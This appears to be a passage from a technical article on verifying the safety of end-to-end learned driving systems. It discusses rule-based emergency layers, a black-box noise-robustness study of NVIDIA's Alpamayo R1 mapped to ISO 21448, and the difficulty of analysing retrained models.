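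Wayve, a British company, also trains one network for the whole driving task. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram but no details of how it works. Wayve has written about improving the latent representations of an "Emergency Reflex" subsystem, which suggests that it is learned too. A Nissan prototype from September 2025 combined Wayve's AI driver with Nissan's perception technology, according to GreenFleet's *Nissan to introduce AI driver assistance tech from Wayve*. Engineers could analyse Nissan's part if it uses fixed rules to check the AI driver, but not if it only supplies the driver with more data.

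Of these companies, NVIDIA has announced the most conventional safety layer. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes the software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end driving system with a "parallel classical safety stack". For robotaxis, NVIDIA offers deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking, which engineers can combine with an end-to-end model. Engineers can derive error patterns for the safety layer, though not inside the learned driver.

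### Working backwards through a safety layer

Suppose the learned driver does not respond to the stopped vehicle and holds 15 metres per second. A separate emergency system has its own detector and brakes at 8 metres per second squared as soon as it detects the vehicle within 20 metres. The car needs 14.1 metres to stop, and it covers 1.5 metres per frame before braking.

If the emergency system's detector misses the first three frames, braking starts at 15.5 metres and the car stops in time. If it misses four, braking starts at 14 metres and the car hits the vehicle at 1 metre per second. Without a tracker or any reaction delay, the hazardous error pattern at this speed is therefore missing the first four frames within 20 metres. Engineers derived this pattern without using any information about the learned driver, so it stays valid when developers retrain that driver.

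The drawback is a strict requirement on the learned driver. If the layer produces this pattern in one approach in 10,000, its failure rate far exceeds a limit of one in 100 million. Engineers would have to show that the learned driver also fails in no more than one in 10,000 of those approaches. They can't take that figure from the driver's average performance, because the same fog or unusual vehicle may cause both to fail.

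An emergency brake also covers only some hazards. It can brake when the learned driver fails to, but it can't prevent the learned driver from braking hard when the road ahead is empty and another car is close behind.

### Noise limits for a vision-language-action model

In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) test a learned driving model without examining its internals and express the results in the terms of ISO 21448. They work for NVIDIA and used the company's Alpamayo R1, an open model with 10 billion parameters. It produces a path of 64 points and a sentence explaining the path.

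They ran the model on 1,996 real driving clips, first unchanged and then with each of eight disturbances to the camera images: four strengths of random noise (10, 30, 50 and 70), two densities of fog, one darkening and one brightening. This gave 15,968 disturbed runs. For each type of scenario, they looked for the strongest noise at which the average path error stayed less than 15 per cent above its value on clean images.

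They also grouped errors by severity. When a disturbance changed the model's explanation, they measured the distance between the new path and the path produced from clean images, then used a statistical model to sort these distances into six bands. In the table, errors in the top two bands are classed as severe. The last column is the share of errors that were severe multiplied by how often the explanation changed.

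| Scenario | Clips | Noise limit | Severe, if the explanation changed | Severe with changed explanation, of all disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 8.8% | 3.1% |

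A seventh scenario, moving slightly to the right within the road, had a limit of 30 but only seven clips.

For all clips together, the noise limit was 50, which is stricter than four of the six scenarios in the table need. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that the scenarios differ because traffic lights and crossing vehicles remain visible in heavy noise, whereas lane keeping and following depend on fine measurements of position and distance. On the clips with a scenario label, the average error at noise level 70 was 2.214 metres, half a centimetre above the allowed 2.209, so the overall limit fell to 50, the next lower level tested.

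The evidence is stronger for some scenarios than for others. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj repeatedly resampled the clips, the limit for turning right stayed at 70 in 97.5 per cent of the samples, and the limit for passing was unchanged in 86.6 per cent. The limits for intersections and stop signals were unchanged in only 58 and 56 per cent.

Stop signals tolerate more noise than lane keeping but have about four times the share of severe errors, so a high noise limit doesn't mean that errors are mild. Priyadershi and Frtunikj say that failures at intersections and stop signals are rare but large, because the model switches between stopping and going. Their counts don't support the claim that failures are rare at intersections, where the explanation changed in 36 per cent of disturbed runs, compared with 26 per cent for lane keeping.

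Readable outputs, such as these explanations, may reveal little about the path. A changed explanation was a useful warning, since the path then moved 5.3 times as far on average as when the explanation stayed the same. But the amount of text that changed had almost no correlation with the size of the path error, and 71 per cent of the changed explanations still named the same type of action.

### Black-box evidence under SOTIF headings

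Priyadershi and Frtunikj map their results to clauses of ISO 21448. They use the noise limit as part of the operational design domain (Clause 5) and as the start of a triggering condition (Clause 7). They use the share of severe errors as a measure of severity and combine it with the noise limit to form an acceptance criterion (Clause 6). The results also support the argument for release (Clause 12). They call the work exploratory and describe the method as a "black-box dose-response" for companies that can't look inside a supplier's model.

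The experiments change the image and measure the path, so they show that noise makes the path worse but not which internal error is responsible. They don't estimate how often such noise occurs on the road or establish how to set the permitted share of severe errors from an accepted level of risk. The severity bands measure the distance between paths, and a large distance can mean that the car stops unnecessarily.

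The average can also hide the failures that matter most for a stopped vehicle. In the 475 clips of following a vehicle, the average error on clean images was 1.75 metres, so the 15 per cent allowance is 26 centimetres per clip, or 125 metres in total. The scenario would still pass if the error grew by 10 metres in twelve clips and stayed the same in the rest. The test also compares planned paths with recorded ones instead of letting the car act on its plans, so it can't show how many bad plans in a row would cause a crash.

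The limits don't transfer directly to cars on sale either. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* reports that developers use Alpamayo models to train smaller networks for vehicles. Those networks may respond differently to noise.

### Steering, traffic and complicated logic

Some limits would remain even if every planner were conventional. Czarnecki and Kuwajima analysed only speeding up and slowing down. For steering, the direction of an error matters as well as its duration. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on each side. If it points 1 degree to the left, it reaches the line in about 3 seconds at 15 metres per second, or 1.5 seconds at 30 metres per second. If the error alternates between left and right, the car may never reach the line. A simple count of wrong steps would not distinguish these cases, so it would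 reject many harmless sequences. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) takes a different approach to steering, pursuing proofs about end-to-end steering in conditions nobody has driven.

Intended behaviour in traffic is hard to specify. Elluswamy showed a Tesla that braked at about 4 metres per second squared when a car ahead began to spin, before that car hit the barrier and bounced back into the lane. A policy based only on the other car's current path would have braked later. To define when a braking delay becomes hazardous in this case, engineers would need a model of how a spinning car rebounds.

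Conventional software can also become too complicated to analyse backwards. The keep-alive rule needs a counter with at least ten values for each object. With twenty objects, the counters have at least 10²⁰ combinations, and a real tracker must also decide which detection belongs to which object. Engineers can often analyse one object at a time, but not if a detection of one vehicle can keep another vehicle's track alive.

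### Keeping the models up to date

The results are only as accurate as the models, which have to be updated when the software changes. If a developer edits conventional software, such as the keep-alive rule, an engineer can find the changed line, correct the limit and repeat the simulations. The WISE-ADS check took 7.5 hours of computer time, so repeating a check of that size for six scenarios would take about two days. The engineers' time probably costs more than the computer time, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima give no figure for it.

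Changes from retraining a learned planner are harder to trace than edits to a written rule, because retraining can change millions of weights at once and leaves no edited rule to inspect. Waymo describes a continuous cycle of collecting difficult cases, retraining and validating. Engineers could keep the same hazardous behaviour pattern in their analysis throughout such a cycle, but they would need new evidence of how often each version of the driving system produces it.

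### What has become of the proposed remedies

Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose tools that extract a small model for one scenario from the complete design or code. Alongside the falsification and specification mining already described, they also propose theorem provers that derive the weakest preconditions. The assumption generator that Păsăreanu and colleagues built for a taxiing aircraft automates part of the derivation, but engineers must supply the controller model, and the amount of calculation grows quickly as the detail increases.

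They hope work on more scenarios will lead to standard models the whole industry can reuse. The 2026 amendment to IEEE 2846 helps with one input to these models, the assumptions about other road users, but each company still has to work out its own hazardous behaviour patterns from those assumptions.

For end-to-end systems, they call for more modular designs and new ways to reason about one module at a time, likely probabilistic and perhaps based on learned causal models. Watson and colleagues' 2025 method combines probabilities from separate driving conditions, but it needs a network that estimates something with a known true value, such as the car's position, so it doesn't solve the problem of latent interfaces. Waymo's readable object list makes its design more modular, but the learned features still bypass the list. The rule-based layers that NVIDIA describes are more practical for now,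 because engineers can analyse the rule-based check even though they can't analyse the learned driving model.
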